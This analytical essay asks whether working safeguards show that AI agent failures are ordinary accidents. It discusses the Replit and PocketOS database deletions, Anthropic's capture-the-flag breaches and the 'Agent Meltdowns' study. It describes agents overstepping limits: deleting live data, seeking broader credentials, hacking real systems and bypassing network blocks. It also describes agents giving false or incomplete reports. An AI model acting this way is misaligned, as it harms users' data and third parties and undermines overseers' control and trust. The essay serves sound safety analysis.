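# Whether the success of conventional safeguards shows that AI agent failures are classical

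## The argument and the incidents behind it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and acts on the results. Since 2025 companies have let agents write code, run commands on servers and change databases, and some of these agents have deleted data or gone beyond the task their users gave them. The fixes were mostly conventional safeguards, such as separate test environments, backups, narrower permissions and a person's approval before a risky step. Because these safeguards often work, some engineers and companies have concluded that the failures are ordinary automation accidents involving a new kind of software. If they are right, the same safeguards should also work for much more capable agents.

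### The Replit deletion

The best-known case dates from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-as-a-service community SaaStr, was testing Replit, a platform whose agent builds apps from plain-language requests. The Stack reported that the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Lemkin had imposed a "code and action freeze", which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission, and according to SaaStr's own site he warned it eleven times in capital letters. After about nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live production database, which contained records of 1,206 executives and about 1,196 companies.

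Nobody had attacked the agent. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which later rebuilt the incident as an experiment, describes an agent with a standing rule against changes, a task that seemed to need a database change, and credentials for the production database. Replit apps at the time used a single database for development and live data, which Lemkin's side had never imagined, according to SaaStr's account. In messages reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), the agent said it had run `npm run db:push`. A command with that name usually applies a project's table definitions to the connected database, which in this case was the live one.

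The agent's messages also included an explanation, that it had "panicked" when queries returned empty results. This deserves little weight, because a language model asked to explain itself generates a plausible explanation that may not match the process that led to the command. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as The Stack noted, so outsiders know much more about what happened to the data than about why it happened.

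The agent then made matters worse by falsely stating that Replit's rollback function could not restore the database and that every earlier version was gone. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. In its account, SaaStr called the episode an attempt at concealment. Patrick Purvis, a vice president at Replit, told IT Brew that the agent had hallucinated, meaning that it had generated a false statement as if it were fact. Fortune reported that week that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up the answer or lacked the information. Replit's public quick-start guide already described rollback, including for database changes, but Amjad Masad, the company's chief executive, said that the agent had no access to the proper internal documents.

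On 20 July Masad announced that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically, which he said would prevent such a deletion "categorically". The company would also improve rollback, make the agent search Replit's documentation, and build a planning-only mode in which users could discuss changes without risking their code. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the separated databases were already in beta. On 1 August Replit (2025) listed in its changelog the agent's new access to the documentation and a redesigned pane that makes the two databases easier to tell apart.

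In the same post, which NDTV quoted, Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". Replit made the repairs before this postmortem. It could put the live database out of the agent's reach without knowing why the agent had run the command.

One complaint remained after the announcement. According to SaaStr's account, Replit's architecture made a true code freeze impossible to enforce, and a planning-only mode would only partly help.

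### The safeguards in the case

Everything Replit announced belongs to the family of conventional safeguards, protections taken from ordinary software or industrial practice.

A *sandbox* is an environment that limits what a program can reach. The separate development database is a sandbox for data, because the agent can wipe every table in it without affecting customers' records. *Least privilege* is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. In July 2025 the agent could write to live data while doing development work. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. The planning-only mode applies the same rule more strictly by letting the agent discuss changes but not make them. HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode* described similar modes from Anthropic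 and from Continue.dev, which makes a coding assistant.

*Rollback*, the safeguard that recovered Lemkin's records, restores an earlier saved state. It works after the harm is done, so it can't help with an email that someone has already read.

A *dry run* previews what an action would do without performing it. Replit's current publishing process comes close to this by flagging database changes that could remove data and letting the user try them on a temporary copy of the live system. An *interlock* blocks an action until a stated condition holds. The publishing process also has an interlock, because the changes reach the live database only after the user approves them. Lemkin's freeze consisted of instructions in a conversation. It was not an interlock, because no part of the software stopped a command that contradicted those instructions.

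### The argument in five steps

The reasoning from such repairs to the nature of the failures goes as follows.

1. Conventional safeguards stop, or would have stopped, the recorded mishaps.
2. Engineers designed those safeguards for classical failures.
3. If a remedy designed for one kind of failure works, the failure is of that kind.
4. So the recorded mishaps are classical failures.
5. So the failures of more capable agents will be classical too.

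A classical failure comes from error, missing information, excess authority or bad design, and involves no attempt to get around safeguards. In a goal-directed failure, the agent pursues a result its users do not want, or uses means they have ruled out, and adapts when it meets obstacles.

Steps 1 and 2 are observations, though step 1 mixes two kinds of evidence. Rollback did restore Lemkin's data. The claim that a separate database would have protected it is counterfactual, but very safe here, because a command cannot delete records in a database it cannot reach. In other cases, the claim that a safeguard "would have stopped" a failure may rest on a good deal of guesswork about what the agent would have done next.

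Step 3 is a general rule for inferring causes from remedies, which no incident report could establish by itself. Step 4 follows logically from the first three, so anyone who accepts the observations but doubts the conclusion has to reject step 3. Step 5 is an extrapolation from one population of agents to another, and it could be false even if steps 1 to 4 were true.

### Who holds which step

The argument is usually implicit. Engineers, companies and commentators state a step or two and leave the rest to the reader.

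Database professionals start from the point that people were accidentally deleting data long before AI agents. Rahul Rastogi, chief innovation officer at the database company SingleStore, told IT Brew about a call around 2012 in which a colleague said "we just deleted 85 terabytes". A person had made the mistake, and the team recovered because it had backups. Rastogi thinks people who run data platforms have generally experienced something similar. Doug Gilbert, chief information officer at the consultancy Sutherland, has also seen many accidental deletions. He told IT Brew that some people remove access controls, backups and isolation when they start using agents, whereas "it should be the same". IT Brew's article also cites a Handy Recovery Advisor survey of 1,000 Americans, in which accidental deletion accounted for 33.9% of reported data losses, damaged devices for 22.7%, and viruses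 and other malware for 16%.

These recollections support step 2 well and make step 1 plausible, but they do not support step 4. Although people have long deleted databases by accident, an agent's deletion could have a different cause, and neither Rastogi nor Gilbert claimed otherwise.

A second case from the same month fits the classical description better than Replit's does. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recounts how a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent went on as if it had succeeded. It moved the files one after another to a destination that did not exist, which destroyed them. Then it listed the old folder, found it empty and reported that this stage of the work was complete. The agent's record of the file system no longer matched the real one, and the failure involved no obstacle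 or prohibition. Vanlightly recommends a journal that logs each operation before it takes effect, versioned data and read-only backups, all of which come straight from databases and file systems. He adds that recovery may have to be handled outside the agent, because the fault that caused the damage can also spoil the agent's attempt to repair it.

Amazon has come closest to asserting step 4 outright. In December 2025, its engineers used Kiro, the company's own coding agent, to change a cloud service. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report, which cited four sources for the claim that Kiro caused an outage when it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". In a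 separate statement, Amazon described a brief interruption to one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions. It blamed a misconfigured role and said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon's fixes included an interlock, mandatory peer review for production access.

Gizmodo answered that a person could have made the same error, but that an agent did. Both points can be true. The permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why an agent that was asked to make certain changes chose to make them by deleting. Amazon's argument is also shorter than the five-step one. Amazon inferred the kind of failure from the fault it found, the misconfigured role, and did not appeal to the success of the repair.

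A commentator on the case of PocketOS, a small software company, asserted step 4 and then drew back from it. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), the company's founder, Jer Crane, gave a routine task to Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude, in late April 2026. The work was in a staging environment, a practice copy of the live system. When a credential did not match, the agent searched for another, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the production database and its backups, all in nine seconds. Railway, the hosting company, later recovered the data.

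An O'Reilly commentary traces the damage to a token that gave far too much access and had never expired, problems that at first glance have "very little to do with AI itself". It later partly withdraws this, because agents amplify bad practice and work too fast for anyone to notice a mistake halfway. It also concedes that a narrower token would not have been a complete fix, because the agent already had a limited one, "went looking for a better token" and found it. The author had heard of the same thing happening to a client. An over-broad token left on a disk is a classical hazard, but the agent's search for it after the first credential failed is much harder to class as a slip.

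Few people openly defend step 5, but the reaction to the incidents of summer 2026 leaned towards it. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models also reached outside systems during security tests. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objected that the phrases "going rogue" and "escape" suit the companies by drawing attention away from human responsibility. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, made a similar point in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, disagreed with him there. Hobbhahn did not suppose that the model had developed malicious goals of its own, but he thought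 "rogue" a fair word because breaking into another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* most clearly shows the practical side of step 5. It recommends least privilege and network segmentation for such agents, as security teams have long used for people and ordinary software. The article recommends these remedies without making a claim about causes, and it sorts the two companies' incidents into different classes of failure. Anthropic's models got out through a configuration error and treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. According to the article, OpenAI's model appears to have recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle to the task.

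## What counts as a classical or a goal-directed failure

Amazon's "user access control issue" and Hobbhahn's "rogue" each describe something real about an incident, but neither term is defined exactly enough to classify the next incident.

A failure is goal-directed only if the agent adjusts to obstacles and either produces an unwanted result or uses forbidden means. An agent that finds a second download link when the first is dead has adjusted to an obstacle, but it has done nothing unwanted or forbidden. An agent that deletes the wrong table once and carries on with its work has produced an unwanted result without pursuing it, so the failure is classical. One incident can contain both kinds of failure, as the PocketOS deletion appears to.

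### Familiar causes, outcomes and remedies

Someone who calls a failure classical may mean that its cause, its outcome or its remedy is familiar. A wiped database is a familiar outcome, whatever caused it. A backup is a familiar remedy, and it restores the records equally well after a typing mistake, a disk fault or sabotage. Calling the cause familiar is a separate claim about the process that led to the deletion, such as someone typing a command into the wrong window.

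The five-step argument moves from claims about remedies to a conclusion about causes. Its first two steps establish that old safeguards work and that engineers designed them for old problems. By step 4, "classical" means that nothing in the agent was working against the safeguard, although none of the observations were about that. This change in meaning is easy to miss because the argument uses the same word throughout.

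Outcomes are also a poor guide to causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The data would leak whether Copilot failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests or identified them as malicious and complied anyway, and public information did not settle which had happened. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, similarly object that existing classifications may count both an agent stuck in a loop and an agent that gradually violates a safety rule as "planning failures".

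### Patterns from older automation

Research on cockpits, control rooms and other automated workplaces has identified many of the familiar causes of failure. One is the *mode error*, in which an operator does what would be right in one setting of a machine while the machine is in another. For example, a pilot might enter a descent angle when the autopilot is set to read the number as a rate of descent. An AI agent makes a comparable error if it runs a command meant for a test database while connected to the live one.

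*Automation surprise* occurs when a machine behaves as its designers built it to, but not as its operator expected, usually because the operator misunderstands the machine's state or rules. Users who assume that their development work can't touch live data are vulnerable to it.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can leave people with the hardest parts of a job. Designers automate what they know how to, and the operator must watch the machine and take over when something unusual happens. But people are bad at watching a process that rarely goes wrong, and they lose skills they no longer practise. Someone who must catch one dangerous command after approving an agent's harmless ones all afternoon is in much the same position.

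Bainbridge also pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. So even simple machines adjust to disturbances. But unlike a goal-directed agent, such a controller holds to a target its designers chose, using the means they gave it, so it doesn't switch to another pipe when someone closes a valve.

### Faults and attackers

Engineers also sort protections by the source of danger. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) defines *safety requirements* as limits on the harm a system may cause under accidental or environmental faults, and *security requirements* as limits on its behaviour in the presence of an adversary. The two call for different assumptions about the next failure, because an attacker may look for a way around a safeguard, whereas installing a backup does not change where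 a disk wears out.

An agent that pursues an unwanted result with no outside attacker is hard to classify as either a safety or a security problem. The absence of an attacker suggests a safety problem. But if the agent looks for another way after a safeguard refuses it, its next action depends on the safeguard, which is what security engineers expect of an attacker. Yu and colleagues separate adversarial failures from "structural" ones that arise with benign input. Their structural class includes such cases, but it is very broad, covering both agents that repeat actions fruitlessly and agents that cross boundaries.

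The safeguard alone also doesn't settle which box a failure belongs in. Hong and colleagues give the example of a company that requires approval for refunds above $50. An attack or an honest mistake could violate this rule, and they point out that whether it counts as a safety or a security requirement depends on which risk one has in mind. In three benchmarks for agents with narrow jobs, such as airline customer service, they found that conventional software checks could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements. Of these enforceable requirements, 95% needed only simple checks. This makes step 1 plausible well beyond the published incidents, but the figures measure which rules software can enforce, not why agents break them.

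### A test with three questions

Three questions about an agent's behaviour help to sort a case.

1. Did the agent have the information that the act was harmful or out of scope?
2. Did it act anyway?
3. Did it reroute when something blocked it?

"Having the information" means the information was in the material the model was working from, such as the user's instructions, an error message or an earlier result. If it was absent, the failure looks classical, because missing information is one of the classical causes. If it was present, missing information can't explain the failure, but the agent may still have overlooked or misread it.

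The second question matters mainly when the answer to the first is yes. An agent that acts against available information may have disregarded it, or may have failed to connect it with the act. Lemkin's freeze is one such case, because the prohibition was in the conversation and the agent ran the command anyway. Investigators can sometimes tell which explanation is right by rerunning the agent with the information made more prominent. If the agent no longer acts that way, it had probably overlooked or misunderstood the information. If it describes the risk correctly and still goes ahead just as often, misunderstanding alone doesn't explain the act.

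*Rerouting*, taking another path to the same result after one is blocked, is the strongest evidence of goal-directedness, because a slip is unlikely to recur in a new form that gets around the obstacle. Persistence alone doesn't count, since an agent stuck in a loop also persists, and a loop is a classical fault. In a small test of seven older models, Yu and colleagues recorded such a loop in an agent that calculated an average profit correctly and then repeated the same calculation until it ran out of turns.

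Rerouting alone does not make a failure goal-directed, because users often want an agent to find another way. The third question has no answer when the agent never met an obstacle or the run ended at the first one. Recording a "no" in these cases would treat missing evidence as support for the classical view.

Whether a failure is goal-directed is a matter of degree. An agent may try one alternative or fifty, and may stop at an explicit prohibition or only at a physical barrier. Its behaviour is goal-directed if the result it is working towards helps explain why its actions change, and this doesn't require the agent to be conscious or malicious. Ezell and colleagues similarly define cognitive errors, such as failures of observation, understanding or decision-making, as observable flaws in an agent's outputs or behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind behind them.

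### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, shows how much classifying a failure can depend on further tests. The review behind it began after OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack and covered 141,006 test runs. In six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

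The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The prompt also set no limits on where to look.

According to Anthropic's July account, the models mistakenly believed that the real systems they reached were part of the exercise. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. On this account, the answer to the first question is no, and the incidents are classical.

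In September Anthropic revised that judgement. The company said it should not have relied only on what the models had written to make such strong claims about their beliefs. It now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, because they read the evidence selectively in favour of carrying on, and recklessness, because they were willing to risk harm to finish the task. It also reported a fourth incident, from January, which it had not yet studied as closely.

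The test gives different results for the three original incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name online. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real, and it continued the attack anyway. A false belief about scope explains much of this case, even though it looks like the clearest example of acting against information. The model had information that the target was real, but not that it was off limits. It had assumed that the company was in scope because the exercise network led there and the names matched, and it almost never checked this assumption. When Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

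The same explanation works much less well for Claude Mythos 5. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry most people use to install Python software, because a document in the exercise suggested that the fictional company would install it. Early in the run it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and then concluded that the internet was simulated. To register, it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and for money to pay for one, and eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

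The answer to the third question is clearly yes here. On the first question, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each output from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. The outputs contained the information, and the model could interpret it correctly outside the context of the task.

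Anthropic then tested whether the model would have acted differently if it had believed the internet was real. Researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, as it had without the added evidence. If the model had gone ahead only because it thought the internet was fake, it should have acted outside its sandbox much less often.

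Other replays are evidence against determined evasion. Adding one line stating that the host was live on the public internet reduced uploads by the original route to zero, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This looks more like momentum than a settled intention to break rules. The evidence is limited because the replays started partway through a run that was already going wrong, and another Claude model simulated some of the responses from outside systems.

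The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concluded more bluntly that the model was behaving exactly as instructed, on a false premise it defended against contrary evidence. This description is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the failure was classical or goal-directed. A false premise is a classical cause, but if the agent keeps the premise by explaining away whatever would stop the task, the premise persists partly because the agent is pursuing the task.

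The last of the three models, an internal research model, lost its target when the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It tested whether its internet access was real, concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet, and broke into a neighbouring system that it took for another contestant's target. It stopped when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the stop was less encouraging than it had looked in July. When the instructions let the model end a broken exercise without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of finding its target down. Part of the cause was therefore a design fault, since the original exercise gave the model no way to end it.

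Anthropic classes the behaviour as misalignment but still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. These positions are compatible, because isolation could have prevented the incidents even if misalignment caused them.

### Agents that meet ordinary errors

Anthropic's models had instructions to hack something, but the agents in *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, May 2026) received everyday requests, such as summarising a file or analysing data at a web address. They worked in a container, an isolated software environment, that could simulate seven ordinary errors: a missing file, a missing software component, a denied permission, a requirement for administrator rights, and a web page that returned "not found", loaded only in part or temporarily refused further requests. Each task had a matched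 control, a copy without the error.

The main experiments covered eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. A small pilot added Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Another language model labelled each run for thirteen kinds of unsafe behaviour and rated their severity. Human experts checked 260 behaviours and agreed with its labels for the kind of behaviour 96.5% of the time.

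Jha and colleagues found at least one behaviour of medium or high severity in 1,297 (about 65%) of 2,000 runs with a simulated error. In 406 successful runs without errors, they found only one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity, so the errors evidently triggered the behaviour. They call this an "accidental meltdown", unsafe behaviour in response to a benign error with no adversary involved.

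Meltdowns were also widespread. Jha and colleagues found them in 164 of 208 combinations (78.8%) of a model, a harness and a kind of behaviour. Elsewhere the paper gives 173 of 221, which is nearly the same share. These figures count the combinations that produced a behaviour at all, so they don't measure the chance that a given run goes wrong.

"Meltdown" describes an outcome, and the runs given that label had quite different causes. In one run, an agent requested a data file and received a "not found" error. It then retrieved an ordinary web page from a Google address, treated the page's code as the missing data, and reported findings from it. This is a classical error because the harm came from mistaking one kind of file for another. The agent did look elsewhere for the data, but nobody had forbidden it to do so.

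In a trial run during the study's preparation, an agent got a "not found" error on a researcher's website, then found the researcher's public code repositories and read every text file in them. One file contained a well-known AI safety benchmark, including requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and campus security eventually became involved. The agent had worked hard to get around the error, but it had no warning in the request or the error that reading those files would cause harm.

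Permission errors are harder to classify, because an agent that is refused access learns that there is a limit. In one run, an agent that could not open a local file searched the system until it found it had administrator rights. It used them to print the whole environment, which exposed the protected value and the research team's OpenAI key. One could argue that the user had authorised access to the protected value by asking about the file and leaving administrator rights available without a password, but this would not extend to the unrelated secrets.

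The Claude Code pilot provides the clearest example of a yes to all three questions. An agent got a "not found" error, investigated, and worked out that the network blocked certain domains. It stopped and recorded its findings. A setting that tells the agent to persist until it reaches its goal then prompted it to continue, and it bypassed the block in two ways. It also saved instructions for the bypass in a memory that future agents would read, and did not mention this in its final answer. The persistence setting, a human design choice, contributed to the failure, but the agent had identified the block before bypassing it.

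The study's headline rate can't be used as a rate of goal-directed failure, because its categories include actions some users would welcome, such as advising the user to loosen file permissions or searching widely for public copies of a missing file. In their final reports, agents didn't mention 41% of the more serious behaviours they had carried out. These omissions don't prove an intention to conceal, because a model can also leave something out by summarising badly.

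Among the OpenAI models, five of the thirteen behaviours became steadily more common with capability and size, including web reconnaissance and the circumvention of remote access controls. These are among the behaviours that depend most on finding a way past an obstacle. Jha and colleagues caution that they had relatively few runs for models other than GPT-5. The result matters for step 5, the extrapolation to more capable agents. If the pattern holds, rerouting will account for a larger share of failures as models improve, and a record of weaker agents' failures will understate that share.

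## What a working safeguard reveals about the cause

Anthropic could replay its models' runs and change what the models had been told. Most companies that lose data to an agent just add a safeguard, and when the problem doesn't come back, they treat that success as their main evidence about what went wrong. Step 3 of the argument is a general form of this inference: if a remedy designed for one kind of failure works, the failure is of that kind. Doctors have long reasoned from remedies to causes in the same way, and medical researchers have measured how badly it can mislead them.

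### Diagnosis from the response to treatment

Doctors call inferring a disease's cause from the treatment that works *ex juvantibus* reasoning, from the Latin for "from that which helps". Lacasse and Leo (2005) illustrate its weakness in *Serotonin and Depression*. Aspirin cures headaches, but this doesn't prove that a shortage of aspirin in the brain causes them.

Lacasse and Leo disputed the theory that depression comes from a shortage of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. Supporters cited the success of SSRIs, antidepressants that act on serotonin, as evidence. Lacasse and Leo answered that US regulators had approved SSRIs for eight psychiatric diagnoses, and that a single chemical fault was unlikely to cause all eight. They also cited trials in which bupropion and reboxetine worked just as well against depression, although neither drug significantly affects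 serotonin.

Both objections apply to safeguards. A backup helps with several kinds of failure, as an SSRI helps with several conditions, so its success doesn't show which one occurred. Several safeguards can also prevent the same failure, just as several treatments can relieve depression. A separate development database, a read-only credential or a required approval would each have protected Lemkin's records. If each safeguard's success revealed a different cause, the Replit deletion would have three causes. A defender of step 3 can reply that all three are classical, but the safeguards all came from the classical list, so any success would have counted as evidence of a classical cause, whatever the actual cause was.

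*Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant?*, a reply to later critics of the theory, argues that antidepressants can work whether or not the theory is true, but that trials of their efficacy could still give it some *ex juvantibus* support (evidence about a cause from what treats it). Likewise, a safeguard can work even if the classical explanation is false, and its success can still be weak evidence for that explanation. The evidence is weaker the more often the safeguard would also work if the cause were different.

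Researchers have measured this for nitroglycerin, a drug that widens blood vessels and relieves angina, the chest pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart. Doctors often took relief as a sign that the pain came from the heart. In 2003 Henrikson and colleagues tested this rule on 459 patients who had gone to an emergency department with chest pain. *Can chest pain relief by nitroglycerin predict active CAD*, their account of the study, describes how patients rated their pain from 1 to 10 before and after one dose. Relief meant a fall of at least half. The researchers then used blood tests, artery scans, stress tests and medical histories to determine who had active coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart.

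Nitroglycerin relieved the pain of 49 of the 141 patients with the disease (35%) and 113 of the 275 without it (41%). The researchers could not find a definite cause for the pain of the other 43. The drug worked slightly more often when the pain did not come from the heart, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Other definitions of relief gave similar results.

Henrikson and colleagues suggest two reasons. Nitroglycerin also treats spasms of the oesophagus, another common cause of chest pain, and patients may feel better because someone has attended to them. The study had weaknesses, since it counted only the first dose, relied on patients' own ratings and left the choice of some heart tests to the patients' doctors. But BestBETs, which reviews evidence for emergency medicine, reached the same conclusion from this and other studies. The 2010 guidelines quoted by EBM Consult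 also advise emergency staff not to use relief as a diagnostic test.

In an editorial summarised by Sadovsky in *Tips from Other Journals*, Gibbons allowed that the finding may be right for acute chest pain, but held that the response to nitroglycerin remains a useful diagnostic tool for patients with chronic, stable chest pain. The same response to the drug can therefore be informative in one group of patients but not in another. This matters for step 5 because a sandbox's success with today's agents may not mean the same thing as its success with agents that are much better at getting out.

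### How far a success should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a failure was classical before anyone saw how the remedy performed, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable an observation is under one hypothesis divided by how probable it is under the other. For a working safeguard it is:

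likelihood ratio = P(safeguard works, if classical) ÷ P(safeguard works, if goal-directed)

The nitroglycerin study illustrates the rule. Among the patients with a clear diagnosis, the odds of coronary disease were 141 to 275, a probability of about 34%. Nitroglycerin relieved the pain of 34.8% of those with the disease and 41.1% of those without it, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.85. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives odds of 49 to 113, a probability of about 30%, so a doctor who saw the pain go away learned little about whether the patient had coronary disease.

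Nobody has measured the equivalent rates for agents in use, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose 80% of agent failures are classical, and a sandbox holds in 99% of classical cases and 95% of goal-directed ones. The second rate can be high because some goal-directed agents never try to leave, and others try and fail. The prior odds are 4 to 1, and the likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04. If the sandbox holds, the odds rise to about 4.17 to 1, and the probability that the failure is classical rises from 80% to about 81%.

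If 800 of 1,000 failures are classical and 200 are goal-directed, a sandbox might contain 792 of the classical failures and 190 of the goal-directed ones. Classical failures would then make up about 81% of the 982 contained cases, almost the same as their 80% share of all 1,000.

The likelihood ratio depends on how a safeguard performs under each cause. Step 2 of the argument, that engineers designed these safeguards for classical failures, is not part of this calculation because the designers' intentions affect performance only indirectly.

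Breaches are much more informative than successes. In the same thousand failures, the sandbox is breached in 18 cases, 8 classical and 10 goal-directed. A single breach would therefore lower the probability of a classical failure from 80% to about 44%. An engineer who wants to learn about causes should study the few breaches closely.

Small pieces of evidence can add up, though not easily. If one agent ran twenty times in the same sandbox, and each run was independent evidence about a single underlying cause, twenty successes would raise the 80% to about 90%. This result depends on the assumed gap between 99% and 95%. If the sandbox held in 98% of goal-directed cases instead of 95%, the probability would rise only to about 83%. Successes from twenty unrelated incidents don't combine this way, because each incident has its own cause.

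The inference in step 3 would be stronger if goal-directed agents escaped much more than 5% of the time. If they escaped half the time, one success would raise the 80% to about 89%. But the sandbox would then be poor protection against such agents. The more reliably a safeguard works whatever the cause, the less we can learn about the cause from its success. The success of safeguards therefore can't be both strong evidence of classical failure and a reason not to worry about the alternative.

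The result is very different for a remedy that acts on one cause, such as a message telling the agent about a hazard. Suppose the agent was unaware of the hazard in 80% of failures, and the message prevents harm in 90% of those cases and in 20% of the cases where the agent already knew. The likelihood ratio for a success is 0.90 ÷ 0.20, or 4.5, so one success raises the odds that the agent was unaware from 4:1 to 18:1. The probability rises from 80% to about 95% after one success, or falls to about 33% after one failure.

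If the message helps, the agent was probably unaware of the hazard, because the message would rarely help if something else were wrong. But the test doesn't fully separate classical failures from goal-directed ones. An agent that knew about the hazard may still have misunderstood an instruction, which is also a classical cause.

### Where each safeguard acts

A sandbox and a warning reveal different amounts because they act at different points in the chain of events that ends in harm:

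cause → decision → action → harm

In the Replit deletion, the harm was the loss of records, the action was the command that wiped them, and the decision was the agent's choice to run that command. The cause was whatever led the agent to make that choice during a freeze.

Rollback happens after the harm, so its success shows that an intact copy existed and that someone could reach it. It provides no evidence about why the agent made the harmful decision, unless there is reason to think that some agents would also try to damage the copies.

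A sandbox lets the agent's command run, but only on data that nobody needs, so the command does no harm. Least privilege also prevents the harm, because the live system refuses the command. When either safeguard works, it shows that the harm depended on the agent's access. This is useful to know about the environment, like Amazon's finding about a misconfigured role, but it does not explain why the agent chose the command. If a sandbox holds, the agent may never have tried to leave, or it may have tried and failed. To tell which, engineers need a log of what the agent attempted.

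An interlock acts between the agent's decision and the action. If the software records the blocked request, investigators at least know that the agent chose the act. The agent's next step is better evidence of the cause than the block is. The agent may report the problem and stop, or it may reroute by looking for another command with the same effect. An investigator who records only that the interlock held loses this evidence. If the interlock depends on a person's approval, a refusal reveals more about that person's judgement than about the agent's.

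A dry run can change an agent's decision by giving it information and a pause. Suppose an agent is about to run a command that recreates a table, and the preview lists 1,206 records it would remove. If the agent reads the preview and withdraws the command, it probably had not recognised the danger, though it might have reconsidered simply because it got a second turn. If it goes ahead after reading the preview, missing information becomes a less likely explanation, though the agent may have misread the list. If the preview goes to a person who cancels the command, we don't learn what the agent would have done with the same information.

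In general, the later a safeguard acts, the more causes can lead to the event it handles, so its success is weaker evidence for any one of them. For the same reason, Replit could make its repairs before its postmortem.

### The backups at PocketOS

Whether rollback succeeds depends mainly on where the copies are, as the deletion at PocketOS showed. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent looked for a token only after deciding to delete a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files. It found one that PocketOS had created for adding and removing web domains, and Crane had no idea that this token could also delete volumes. Railway's API, which programs use to send it commands, carried out the request without requiring confirmation.

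The backups disappeared as well, because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. The most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

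Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of Monday 27 April announcing that Railway had recovered the missing data. In Railway's public account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" in case of hardware failure, natural disaster or the loss of a data centre. He adds that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable, but he doesn't specify which copies Railway used for the recovery.

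Rollback seemed to have failed on Saturday and had succeeded by Monday, but the agent's reasons for deleting the volume were the same on both days. If the disaster backups supplied the missing records, step 3 also leads to an absurd result. It would imply that the deletion was a hardware failure or a natural disaster, because a remedy designed for those worked. The inference from a working safeguard to a classical failure has the same form.

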